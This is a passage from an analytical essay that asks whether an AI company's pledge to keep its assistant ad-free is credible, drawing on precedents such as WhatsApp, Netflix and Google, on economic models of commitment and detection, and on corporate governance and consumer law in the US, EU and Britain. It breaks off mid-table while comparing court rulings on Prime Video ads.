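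The messaging service WhatsApp published a fuller case against ads in *Why we don't sell ads* in June 2012. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had worked at Yahoo for a combined twenty years. They wrote that when advertising is involved "you the user are the product", and that companies that sell ads have their engineers mine data. WhatsApp instead charged about a dollar a year, and when people asked why, the founders asked them to consider the alternative, advertising.

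When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014, Koum assured users that there would be "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped the fee that the 2012 post had defended, but said this did not mean it would introduce third-party ads. Acton left in 2017 and later told Forbes that he had clashed with Facebook over how to make money from the service. Koum left in 2018. In June 2025, almost thirteen years after the post, Meta (formerly Facebook) announced ads in WhatsApp.

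Meta put WhatsApp's ads in a separate tab, among status updates and channels, and kept them out of personal chats. It can argue that this honours the 2014 statement, which promised that no ads would interrupt users' communication, but not the 2012 statement, which rejected ads altogether. The people who wrote the 2012 post had since sold the company to Meta, which had never shared their objection to ads.

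Netflix reversed its position on advertising without a change of ownership. In July 2019 it told shareholders that being ad-free was a deep part of its brand, and that when they read speculation about a move into ads they should "be confident that this is false". It expected its business to be more valuable in the long run if it stayed out of the competition for ad revenue. In April 2022 it reported its first loss of subscribers in more than a decade, about 200,000 in one quarter. Reed Hastings, then its co-chief executive, said the same day that he had been against the complexity of advertising but was a bigger fan of consumer choice. Netflix began selling a plan with ads in the United States that November for $6.99 a month.

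Netflix took a firm tone against ads in its 2019 letter, but its stated reason was a business judgement. When growth stopped, Netflix changed that judgement, and nothing else in the letter committed it to staying ad-free. It kept its existing plans without ads, so subscribers who paid the full price lost nothing directly. Amazon, by contrast, put ads into the Prime Video plan its customers already had, and some of them sued.

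In most of these cases, the company replaced its promise with a smaller one. OpenAI gave up on having no ads but still promised that ads would not influence answers. Meta kept ads out of chats, and Netflix kept some plans ad-free. The smaller promise may matter more to users of an assistant because it concerns the answers, but it is also harder for them to verify. Google made a promise of this smaller kind when it said it would not accept payment for inclusion, and for shopping that promise lasted eight years.

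### Services that have stayed ad-free

Some services have kept ads out for much longer. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, has taken no advertising since its founding in 1936. It buys the products it tests, and its members and donors pay for most of the work. But it may now earn a commission when readers click through to a retailer from its website, which gives it some commercial interest in what they buy. It says the money supports its non-profit mission.

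Wikipedia has never carried ads. In February 2002, its co-founder Larry Sanger mentioned that the small web company then funding it might start selling ads on the site. Much of the Spanish-language community left within weeks in response and set up a rival, Enciclopedia Libre, at the University of Seville, which they could do because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the articles. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation has run Wikipedia since 2003, mostly on small donations.

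Brian Acton co-founded WhatsApp, which dropped its promise not to run ads after Facebook acquired it. After leaving Facebook, he put $50 million into starting the non-profit Signal Foundation in 2018. Its private messaging app, Signal, has no ads, and Signal tells its users that no major technology company can ever acquire it.

All three are non-profits, so they have no shareholders who would profit from ads. Readers, members and donors fund them, and many give because there are no ads and might stop if that changed. Wikipedia's volunteer writers could also leave and copy the articles to another site. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can switch to a rival, but they can't copy the model and keep using it without the company.

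Non-profit ownership may not be what keeps ads out. OpenAI was a non-profit from 2015 until 2019, according to Harvard Magazine, and Altman said during his 2024 visit that if he could start again, he would make it a for-profit company. OpenAI's website explained the change on the grounds that advanced AI needs more resources than a non-profit can raise. The two groups do differ in cost. In 2023, Signal expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025. OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 was around 180 times that, though for many more users. Donations can pay for a messaging app or an encyclopedia, but nobody has shown that they could pay for a leading AI assistant.

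Anthropic has features of both groups. Its revenue comes from customers, as it does at Consumer Reports, but it also has outside shareholders and enormous costs, as Netflix did in 2019.

### Why the list gives no base rate

The table compares these cases and gives the number of years from each statement to the first ads or, where there have been none, to early December 2026.

| Statement or practice | Date | Outcome | Years elapsed |
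|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports takes no advertising | 1936 | No ads, but some retail commissions | 90 |
| Brin and Page: ad-funded search will be biased | April 1998 | Google opened AdWords in October 2000 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia runs without ads | January 2001 | No ads | 26 |
| Google: no payment for inclusion in results | April 2004 | Paid product listings announced in May 2012 | 8 |
| Google: no banner ads on results pages | December 2005 | Banner test in October 2013 | 8 |
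| WhatsApp: *Why we don't sell ads* | June 2012 | Ads outside chats announced in June 2025 | 13 |
| Signal Foundation runs an app without ads | February 2018 | No ads | 9 |
| Netflix: talk of a move into ads is false | July 2019 | Plan with ads in November 2022 | 3.3 |
| Perplexity: search free of ad-driven models | April 2024 or earlier | Ads in November 2024, withdrawn by February 2026 | At least 0.6 |
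| Altman: ads are a last resort | May 2024 | Ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 | 1.8 |
| Google: no current plans for ads in Gemini | December 2025 | Job listing for Gemini ads, no ads announced | 1 |
| Anthropic: Claude will remain ad-free | February 2026 | No ads | 0.8 |

Ads followed in seven of the twelve rows, but the table can't be used to estimate how often statements against ads fail, mainly because failures are more likely to be included. When a company that said "no ads" starts selling them, news stories repeat the old quotation. Nobody has a reason to write about a company that continues to have no ads.

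A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 companies speak out against ads and 30 of them later sell ads, and someone compiling a list hears about 80% of the reversals but only 10% of the companies that kept their word. The list will contain 24 reversals and 7 kept promises, a failure rate of 77% when the true rate is 30%. The bias could run the other way if the compiler looked for admirable exceptions, and three of the rows above were included because they are such exceptions.

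People also tend to overlook companies that have closed. Ello, a social network, wrote a ban on selling ads into its corporate charter in 2014 and shut down in 2023. It is rarely cited as a broken promise, but few people would call it a success for ad-free funding.

The twelve rows are not independent either, since four concern Google or its founders. They also mix different kinds of statement, including a forecast in an academic paper, a remark on a stage and a letter to shareholders. The outcome often depends on how the statement is interpreted. For example, WhatsApp counts as a success rather than a failure if "no ads" means none in chats. The recent cases have also had little time to fail. Ten months without ads in Claude is weak evidence about the next ten years, since WhatsApp at the same point was still more than twelve years from its first ad.

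A usable estimate of how often companies abandon ad-free pledges would have to start with the pledges rather than with known outcomes. A researcher could list every consumer internet company that publicly ruled out ads in, say, 2012, decide beforehand what counts as a reversal, and follow all of them, including those that closed or changed owners. Survival analysis, a standard set of statistical methods for data in which some subjects have not yet reached the event being studied, would then give the share of pledges still standing after each year. A user who plans to confide in an assistant for a decade would want to know that share. Nobody appears to have done such a study.

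## When breaking a pledge pays

Nobody has measured how often ad-free pledges fail, but it is possible to work out when a company would gain by breaking one. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Credibility therefore depends on what the company would gain and lose when it is tempted to break the pledge, possibly years later, rather than on how sincere it was when it made the pledge.

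### Why sincere promises can fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a problem that economists now call time inconsistency. A plan can be the best one when someone announces it but no longer the best once other people have acted on it. In one of the paper's examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no dams to protect them. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build the houses, and the government pays for dams it didn't want to build.

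Their other example, patents, is closer to an ad-free pledge. Governments promise patents to encourage people to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would withdraw the protection. Users of an assistant are in a similar position to inventors. A promise of no ads encourages them to confide in the assistant, and what they share later makes it easier to target ads at them and harder for them to switch to a rival, so the company has more to gain from breaking the promise.

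Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who considers the entire future will go back on the plan, because nothing makes a later decision-maker take account of what people did earlier in expectation of the decision. For the same reason, an executive's sincerity in 2026 is weak evidence of what the company will do in 2030. In their flood-plain example, the remedy is a rule that removes the choice, such as a law against building there. Anthropic's pledge contains no such rule, so it depends mainly on reputation.

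### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a company honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers care only about wealth, not honesty for its own sake. Future profit restrains such managers. A company that sells good quality at a healthy margin earns that margin for as long as customers return. If it cheats, it makes a one-time gain but loses the future profit, much as a builder forfeits a deposit if the work is bad. The promise holds only if the future profit is worth more today than the gain from cheating.

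A company with no margin to lose will therefore always cheat, and customers who understand this won't pay extra for its promises. So someone who relies on Claude for neutral advice should hope that Anthropic makes a good profit from being trusted. Klein and Leffler also treat conspicuous spending on advertising as a sign that a company will perform as promised. Anthropic's Super Bowl airtime fits this description because the company can't resell it, so the money was well spent only if the users it attracted stay.

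In their basic model, every customer hears about cheating by the next purchase. They add in a footnote that a company needs a larger margin to stay honest if news of cheating spreads less well, if new customers arrive who haven't heard it, or if people forget. Customers of an AI assistant might not notice the cheating in the first place, since most participants in the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues never noticed that a chatbot was steering them. Any estimate of whether breaking a pledge pays has to include the chance that someone detects it.

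### Two illustrations

The figures in these two cases are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Let P be the extra profit a company earns each year from being trusted as ad-free, because some customers would otherwise leave or pay less. Let A be the yearly profit that advertising would bring.

In an open reversal, the company announces that ads are coming, loses P and gains A. Both amounts would continue year after year, so the company only has to compare them. The pledge holds while P is greater than A. If P is $2 billion and ads would earn $2.5 billion, the company gains $500 million a year by breaking the pledge.

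In a *secret breach*, the company takes money to influence answers and tells nobody. It earns both P and A until someone finds out, and neither afterwards.

Money that arrives later is worth less today, and the discount rate r measures how much less. At r = 10%, an income of $1 a year for ever is worth $10 now, or 1/r. If there is also a yearly chance q that the income will stop for good, it is worth 1/(r + q). (This treats both rates as continuous, which keeps the algebra simple.) Staying honest is therefore worth P/r, and the secret breach is worth (P + A)/(r + q). Honesty pays as long as:

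- P/r ≥ (P + A)/(r + q)
- which means P(r + q) ≥ r(P + A)
- and, after subtracting Pr from both sides, Pq ≥ rA
- so A ≤ Pq/r

If P is $2 billion and r is 10%, keeping the pledge is worth $20 billion. The table shows how the limit on A changes with the detection rate, and what a breach would be worth if hidden ads added $2 billion a year.

| Yearly detection rate, q | Average wait until detection | Value of a breach adding $2 billion a year | Largest A at which honesty pays |
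|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | $26.7 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | 10 years | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | 5 years | $13.3 billion | $4 billion |

Raising the detection rate, q, from 5% to 20% has the same effect on the limit as quadrupling the value of trust. The outside tests and auditor access described in later sections would raise q, and could do so without changing what anyone at the company wants.

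The assumption that detection destroys all of P overstates the penalty for a breach, because some customers would forgive the company and others would never hear about it. If a scandal cost the company only half of P, the limits in the last column would halve, and at a detection rate of 5% a breach would pay once it added more than $500 million a year.

Secrecy also limits how much a company can earn. To sell influence to thousands of advertisers, it would have to tell all of them what it was selling, and any of them could reveal it. A and q would therefore tend to rise together. A secret arrangement with one large business partner is more worrying because it involves far fewer people.

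*Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends Klein and Leffler's argument to customers who spot flaws only some of the time. It finds that sellers may still keep quality up to avoid losing the customers who would notice on a given visit. This incentive works best when the seller can't tell who will notice. But an AI company knows which accounts belong to free users and which to large businesses that test a model before buying it, so it could bias only the answers that people are least likely to check.

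### What ads would earn Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, with $4.731 billion in the first quarter and $11.555 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Most of this money comes from businesses, not from the individual users who would see ads. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 each.

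Anthropic also has plenty of money. Rijo reports that it held $131.7 billion at the end of June, of which $112.4 billion was cash and the rest short-term investments. It made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its reported net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. Anthropic therefore has no urgent need for advertisers, but Mowshowitz estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times what it held in June.

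If ads in Claude earned as much per user as ChatGPT's, which earned at an annualised pace of $3 billion, they would bring in about $440 million a year. This is based on a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER, cited in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. The estimate is crude because it applies a US ratio to worldwide income and treats a holiday peak as normal. Claude's users may also be worth more to advertisers than the average ChatGPT user.

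Even so, $440 million is about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Computing and infrastructure costs had fallen to 48% of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests it loses at least 52 cents of profit for every dollar of lost sales. Assuming all $440 million is profit, since ads next to answers cost little to add, an open reversal would lose money if it drove away customers worth more than about 1.3% of revenue.

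A few departures might be enough to cancel the gain from ads. At its early December pace, OpenAI earns a little over $3 a year in ads for each weekly user. Anthropic's business customers pay an average of under $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude for work other than coding, according to Rijo. Losing one of these employees could cancel the ad income from as many as 270 ordinary users at OpenAI's rate. But a company that buys Claude for its accountants may not care whether the free version carries ads, so P matters as much as A.

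### What users' trust is worth

In an Ipsos survey reported in EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models*, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results make them trust the results less, while under a quarter said the opposite. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants by the research company Zappi, in which 27% said they would become less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. It also cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues, who found that labelling a product the user had asked about as an ad lowered trust in the AI by making the AI seem less neutral.

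These results show that ads affect trust, but they don't show an effect on profit. Someone who trusts ChatGPT a little less and keeps using it costs OpenAI nothing. A Perplexity executive linked trust to profit, telling the Financial Times that users must believe they are getting the best possible answer to be "willing to pay for it". That plausibly explains why P exists, but not how large it is.

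The best available behavioural evidence in Anthropic's favour is an 11% rise in Claude's daily active users after the Super Bowl, a figure EMARKETER attributes to data from the bank BNP Paribas. It is unclear how much of the rise the pledge caused. A Super Bowl advertisement makes people curious about a product whatever it promises, and the version that aired had dropped the line about keeping ads out of Claude. The figure also measures users, not income, and if most of the newcomers stayed on the free plan, they may have cost Anthropic money.

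OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite. On 26 March 2026, about six weeks after its first test began, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users were dismissing the ads. The company was announcing an expansion at the time, so it had an incentive to present the results well. It didn't explain what the metrics were or how large a drop they could have missed, and trust can decline over years. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's later expansion of ads to 89 countries, which would have been an odd choice if users had been leaving in large numbers.

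The surveys and OpenAI's report don't necessarily conflict, because people can dislike ads in principle and still get used to a labelled box at the bottom of the screen. If so, P may be fairly small for an open reversal. OpenAI's result is much weaker evidence about a secret breach, because users who discovered that someone had paid to change their answers would have a far better reason to leave. P could therefore be much larger for a secret breach, even at the same company.

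OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. The share who accept would help show how much they value avoiding ads in practice, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that figure.

### Why a company might reverse only part of a pledge

The illustrations assume that a company either has ads or doesn't, but it can also put them only on its cheaper plans, as OpenAI did. Ji and colleagues model this choice for a company that has no competitors and sets the quality, number of ads and price of every plan. Customers differ in how much they value good answers and choose the plan that suits them best. In the model, ads earn more when the service is better, but they also make the service less useful, because users may get worse recommendations, trust the answers less or hold back details.

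In the model, ads can raise the price paid by people who never see them. What a company can charge for its best plan depends partly on how attractive the next plan down is. When the company puts ads on the middle plans and lowers their quality, premium customers become less willing to switch to them, so it can charge more for the same ad-free service. With the values Ji and colleagues use for their main comparison, their formulas imply that the most demanding customer would pay about 5% more than if the company sold only subscriptions.

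In the model, the half of customers who value quality least get no useful service under subscriptions alone. Ad income pays for some of them to have one, which gives some support to OpenAI's argument that ads widen access. Customers on plans with no ads or only some ads are worse off than under pure subscription, but total welfare, which includes the company's profit, still rises.

The company keeps an ad-free plan only while λ + b is less than δ, where λ is the ad income that comes from better answers, b is the basic income from showing ads at all, and δ is the share of a plan's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys. This is because, for the customer who values quality most, the first few ads on the best plan bring in λ + b and reduce what that customer will pay by δ. In the main comparison, λ is 0.2 and b is 0.15, so their sum is 0.35, well below the δ of 0.6, and the company keeps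 the plan. If better targeting doubled both kinds of ad income, λ + b would reach 0.7 and even the most demanding customers would see ads.

A company that openly reversed its pledge but put ads only on its free plan could keep most of the subscribers who pay to avoid them, and might be able to charge them more. It would then lose less than P and gain more than its ad income. Anthropic's pledge also covers free users, and by this reasoning Anthropic would lose the least money by withdrawing the protection from them.

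The price effect is probably weaker for Anthropic than for the company in the model, because a Claude subscriber can respond to a higher price by switching to ChatGPT. Ji and colleagues find that the pattern holds under a simplified form of competition, but they don't claim to predict what rival companies would charge. They also assume that the company keeps to the plans it announces. They acknowledge that this matters for AI assistants, since users can't fully monitor sponsored answers, and leave the case where the company might not keep to its plans as an open problem. So the model explains when a company would want to sell an ad-free plan, but it assumes that the plan is free of paid influence.

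### What would raise the pressure

More free users would make ads more tempting, because each one costs money to serve and adds to the audience that Anthropic could sell to advertisers. Attracting free users by promoting Claude as ad-free therefore slightly strengthens the case for introducing ads. At ChatGPT's current ad income, Claude would need about 24% of US internet users to raise the rough estimate of $440 million to the $2 billion used for P in the illustrations. That is not far below Gemini's forecast share. Cheaper computing would make ads less tempting. In the model by Ji and colleagues, it leads the company to offer ad-free service to more people, although total ad income can still rise.

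Slower growth would weaken the bond. The formula above assumes that P and A stay constant, but if both grow at a yearly rate g, the limit on A becomes Pq/(r − g). With P at $2 billion, r at 10% and q at 5%, growth of 5% a year raises the limit from $1 billion to $2 billion. If growth then stops, the limit falls back to $1 billion, and a breach starts to pay when A is between those two figures. Netflix gave up its opposition to ads when its growth stopped. Anthropic is far from that point, but its quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it doesn't expect comparable growth to continue.

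The November 2026 listing could make breaking the pledge more or less attractive. Impatient shareholders would have the same effect as a higher discount rate. If r rose from 10% to 20%, the limit at a 5% detection rate would halve, to $500 million. Anthropic's founders keep a narrow majority of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside investors can't simply order a change. But a falling share price would also hurt the staff. Rijo reports $2.2 billion in stock-based pay over six months at a company of about 5,300 people. On the other hand, a scandal hurts a listed company at once, because investors mark down years of expected profit in a day. That makes it harder for managers who hold shares to treat a loss of trust as a distant problem.

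Rivals' ad income may be the hardest pressure to resist, because Anthropic doesn't control it. OpenAI and Google could spend it on better free assistants, and users who care more about quality than about ads would switch, which would reduce P. If ChatGPT's ads reached about $14 billion a year, Claude's potential ad income would be $2 billion by the same rough estimate, even with no new users. But ads elsewhere also make ad-free assistants rarer. If people come to dislike the ads in ChatGPT and Gemini more than OpenAI's early results suggest, they may pay more to avoid them, and P would rise along with A.

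## Who can reverse a pledge, and what the law does

At Anthropic, the authority to break an ad-free pledge rests first with the executives who run the product, and few people could overrule them. Users have to rely on consumer and contract law, which protects them much better against a company that lies about its current practices than against one that later reverses a pledge.

### Who decides at Anthropic

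The pledge is a blog post, so Anthropic can withdraw it without any special procedure. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that executives and staff decide how to build, price and deploy Claude, and the board supervises them. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter, but the board and the managers it appoints make ordinary business decisions, such as introducing ads. Co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, both sit on the board, so ads are unlikely to appear without their agreement.

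The board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four directors, one of them subject to an extra approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, but Popular AI reports that Anthropic's registration statement, filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Trustees who objected to ads would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. The trustees might do this over a scandal, but they seem unlikely to do it over a labelled ad below an answer.

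No trustee specifically represents users. In October the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an original design in which trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. If introducing ads counted as such an action, the trustees could object before users heard about the plan.

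The seven co-founders have separate power through a company they own, which holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warns buyers of its ordinary shares that until then they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

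| Who | Power to introduce ads | Power to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Yes, unless the board objects | Yes |
| Board | Yes, by directing the executives | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly | Indirect, by replacing up to four directors |
| Founders, as shareholders | None directly, though they elect three directors | Indirect, through the same three directors |
| Public shareholders | Practically none | Practically none |
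| Amazon and Google | No ordinary votes | No ordinary votes |

Amazon and Google might have an interest in the decision because of their advertising businesses, but they hold only non-voting shares. Zinner puts these at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, respectively, after the share sale. Their supplier contracts give them rights that their shares don't, though Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show they have used them to apply pressure.

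This structure protects the pledge fairly well against investors. A buyer would also find it hard to take over Anthropic and drop the pledge, as happened at WhatsApp, unless the founders wanted to sell. The structure gives much less protection if the founders come to favour ads, as Netflix's management did. The trust is the main check on them, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees, who have a special class of voting shares, side with them.

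### What the filing and the corporate form require

The registration statement describes a business without ads, but no published account of it suggests that it commits Anthropic to staying ad-free. Anthropic kept revising the document until shortly before the sale, filing *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Zinner's account of the final prospectus mentions no such commitment either.

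Even a promise in the filing would protect investors rather than users. US securities law lets investors sue over false statements in a registration statement if they lose money on the shares. If Anthropic introduced ads and its share price rose, investors would have no loss to claim, even if users felt betrayed.

Anthropic's legal form seems more promising. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Users are among the people its conduct affects.

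Only shareholders can sue if the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation fail to balance the public benefit properly against other interests. The state's statute gives directors no duty to outsiders on account of that benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this corporate form doesn't make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders.

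The listing greatly reduced the shareholding needed to bring such a case. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that its share offering closed on 20 November. At that day's closing price of $88.91, the $2 million threshold came to roughly 22,500 shares. A group of wealthy users, or a pension fund that cares about privacy, could afford that.

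Anyone who sued the directors for dropping the pledge would probably lose. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Anthropic's board could also argue that ads would pay for expanding access to Claude, which the post containing the pledge describes as "central to our public benefit mission". OpenAI's operating company became a Delaware public benefit corporation in October 2025 and announced ads in ChatGPT less than three months later.

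### A false statement or a changed plan

In the United States, the main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Anthropic bought Super Bowl airtime to promote being ad-free, so it would have trouble arguing that this doesn't matter to anyone's choice.

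The law treats claims about the present differently from promises about the future. Anthropic states on its help page about connected apps that Claude takes no payment to recommend them. If the company accepted such a payment and left the page up, the statement would be false from that day, and a later change of plan would be no defence. The February pledge that "Claude will remain ad-free" is harder to use against the company, because a promise about the future generally counts as deceptive only if the company didn't intend to keep it, or had no reasonable basis for it, when making it. The help page is therefore a stronger basis for a deception case than the pledge, although it is a weaker commitment.

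To show that a promise was insincere, a regulator would look for documents, such as a budget from before February 2026 that included ad revenue for 2027. OpenAI had an internal plan of this kind before it announced ads, though it had made no pledge. No such evidence about Anthropic has become public. If Anthropic was sincere and later changed its mind, it could announce ads and then start showing them without having deceived anyone. But if executives decided in March to introduce ads in June and left the pledge online, someone who read it and bought a year's subscription in April would have a good complaint.

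Secret payments for influence would probably be illegal even for a company that had never made a pledge. The FTC treats advertising that passes for independent content as deceptive in itself, as it explained in a 2015 policy statement on ads that imitate the material around them. A pledge therefore makes the most legal difference where the conduct would otherwise be allowed, such as showing labelled ads next to an answer.

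The third possibility is a retroactive change, in which a company applies new rules to information it collected under old ones. The standard example is Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses. It told customers that it would not share their personal information without consent, then changed its privacy policy and rented out data it already held. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, and the company settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC took the same view in 2014, when it warned Facebook to get WhatsApp users' consent before materially changing how it used data already collected.

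For people who have confided in Claude for years, US law may be most useful in protecting their past conversations. Anthropic could openly introduce ads next year, but using conversations from 2026 to target them would be legally riskier. The risk would depend largely on what its privacy policy promised when users had those conversations, because the ad-free pledge doesn't directly mention old data.

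The laws that apply to these pledges are hard to enforce. Users can't sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed the agency's main way of winning refunds in court. State laws let consumers sue, but only if they have lost something. California's unfair competition law requires a loss of money or property, which free users would struggle to show. A subscriber would have to show that the pledge influenced their decision to pay.

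Contract law gives users little more, because the companies write the contracts. In late 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms allowed it to add or remove features and to revise the terms, and users who kept using the service after notice accepted the revision. OpenAI's terms required the company to give at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that would materially harm users. Such contracts usually also include a clause making them the entire agreement, which is meant to exclude statements made elsewhere, such as in blog posts. Anthropic's terms from that period predate the pledge. Unless the company has since added the pledge to its terms, a US court would have little reason to treat it as part of the contract.

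### Stronger rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union also bans misleading commercial practices. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists some that are always unlawful, including showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. Whether an assistant's written answer counts as a search result is not settled, but a paid recommendation presented as advice would also break the general rules on hidden advertising.

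EU contract law goes further than American law because it can make a company's public statements part of its contractual obligations. Under the 2019 directive on digital content and services, a service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements, especially in advertising. "Claude is ad-free and will stay that way" looks like such a statement. The directive can also cover people who provide personal data instead of paying, so some free users may qualify.

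The same directive limits changes to a service during a contract. The company needs a valid reason that the contract provides for, must not charge extra for the change, and must tell users about it clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, users must generally get advance notice and may cancel without charge within 30 days. Many users would find this a modest remedy, because it lets them leave but doesn't stop the company from showing ads.

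Britain has an unusually direct rule. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, anything a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A subscriber who chose Claude because of the pledge could rely on that, and the usual remedy would be a price reduction. But the statement is subject to anything that qualified it on the same occasion. The February post includes Anthropic's sentence about revisiting its approach, which its lawyers would certainly point to, whereas the announcement in April doesn't. (It is also unclear whether a chatbot subscription is a service in this sense or "digital content", which has its own rules.)

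Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to rule that a company misled consumers, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first.

### The test case: ads on Prime Video

Courts have already ruled on cases in which an ad-free subscription service introduced ads. In early 2024 Amazon began showing ads during films and series on Prime Video, the streaming service included in its Prime membership, unless members paid an extra $2.99 a month in the United States or €2.99 in Germany. Subscribers sued in the United States and consumer organisations sued in Germany, and the courts reached opposite conclusions on almost the same facts.

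Wilbert Napoleon, a Californian, renewed his annual Prime membership in June 2023, expecting it to stay ad-free. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Prime Subscriber Suit Against Amazon Over Ads* reports that his complaint cited a 2011 announcement in which Amazon offered "unlimited, commercial-free streaming". He and other subscribers who joined him alleged breach of contract and a violation of Washington State's consumer protection law.

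The subscribers argued that the change was a price increase, since they now had to pay more for what they used to get. Judge Barbara Rothstein rejected their claims, holding that the change was "a benefit modification", which the contract allowed, in a passage McCarty quotes on the film site Movieguide. *Amazon Beats Class Suit Over Prime Video Ads For Good* (Riley, 2025) reports that she ended the case for good in July 2025. The subscribers appealed the following month, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Subscribers Want Appeals Court To Revive Claims Over Streaming Ads*, but no decision on that appeal appears to have been published.

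Germany's national federation of consumer organisations objected to the email in which Amazon had announced the change, and in December 2025 a Munich regional court, LG München I, agreed that the email was misleading. In its judgment, *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (2025), the court acknowledged that the terms of use did not settle how much advertising a film could contain or where. But it inferred that ad-free viewing was part of the contract, because Amazon had called the ads a "change" and offered ad-free viewing for an additional fee of almost a third of the €8.99 membership price. The court concluded that Amazon needed its customers' consent and ordered it to email them a correction within two weeks of the judgment becoming final.

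Seven months later, on 17 July 2026, a higher court, the Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG), rejected that reasoning and dismissed a separate claim (*Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen*, 2026). A consumer centre had sued for compensation on behalf of Prime members, 180,306 of whom had registered by January 2026. It sought a refund of at least half the membership fees for those who hadn't bought the ad-free option.

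The Bavarian judges first noted that the contract did not mention ads. They reasoned that Amazon could have promised not to show them, but that such a promise would need a clear indication in the terms. The terms did describe Amazon's music service, also included in Prime, as ad-free. Years of streaming films without interruptions did not oblige Amazon to continue, the judges found, because otherwise any company practice would become an obligation. The consumer centre cited marketing from 2011 and 2016, but Amazon's statement that it concerned other services went unchallenged. The court also considered what customers could normally expect of a streaming service, and noted that competitors showed ads too.

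| | US federal court | LG München I | BayObLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
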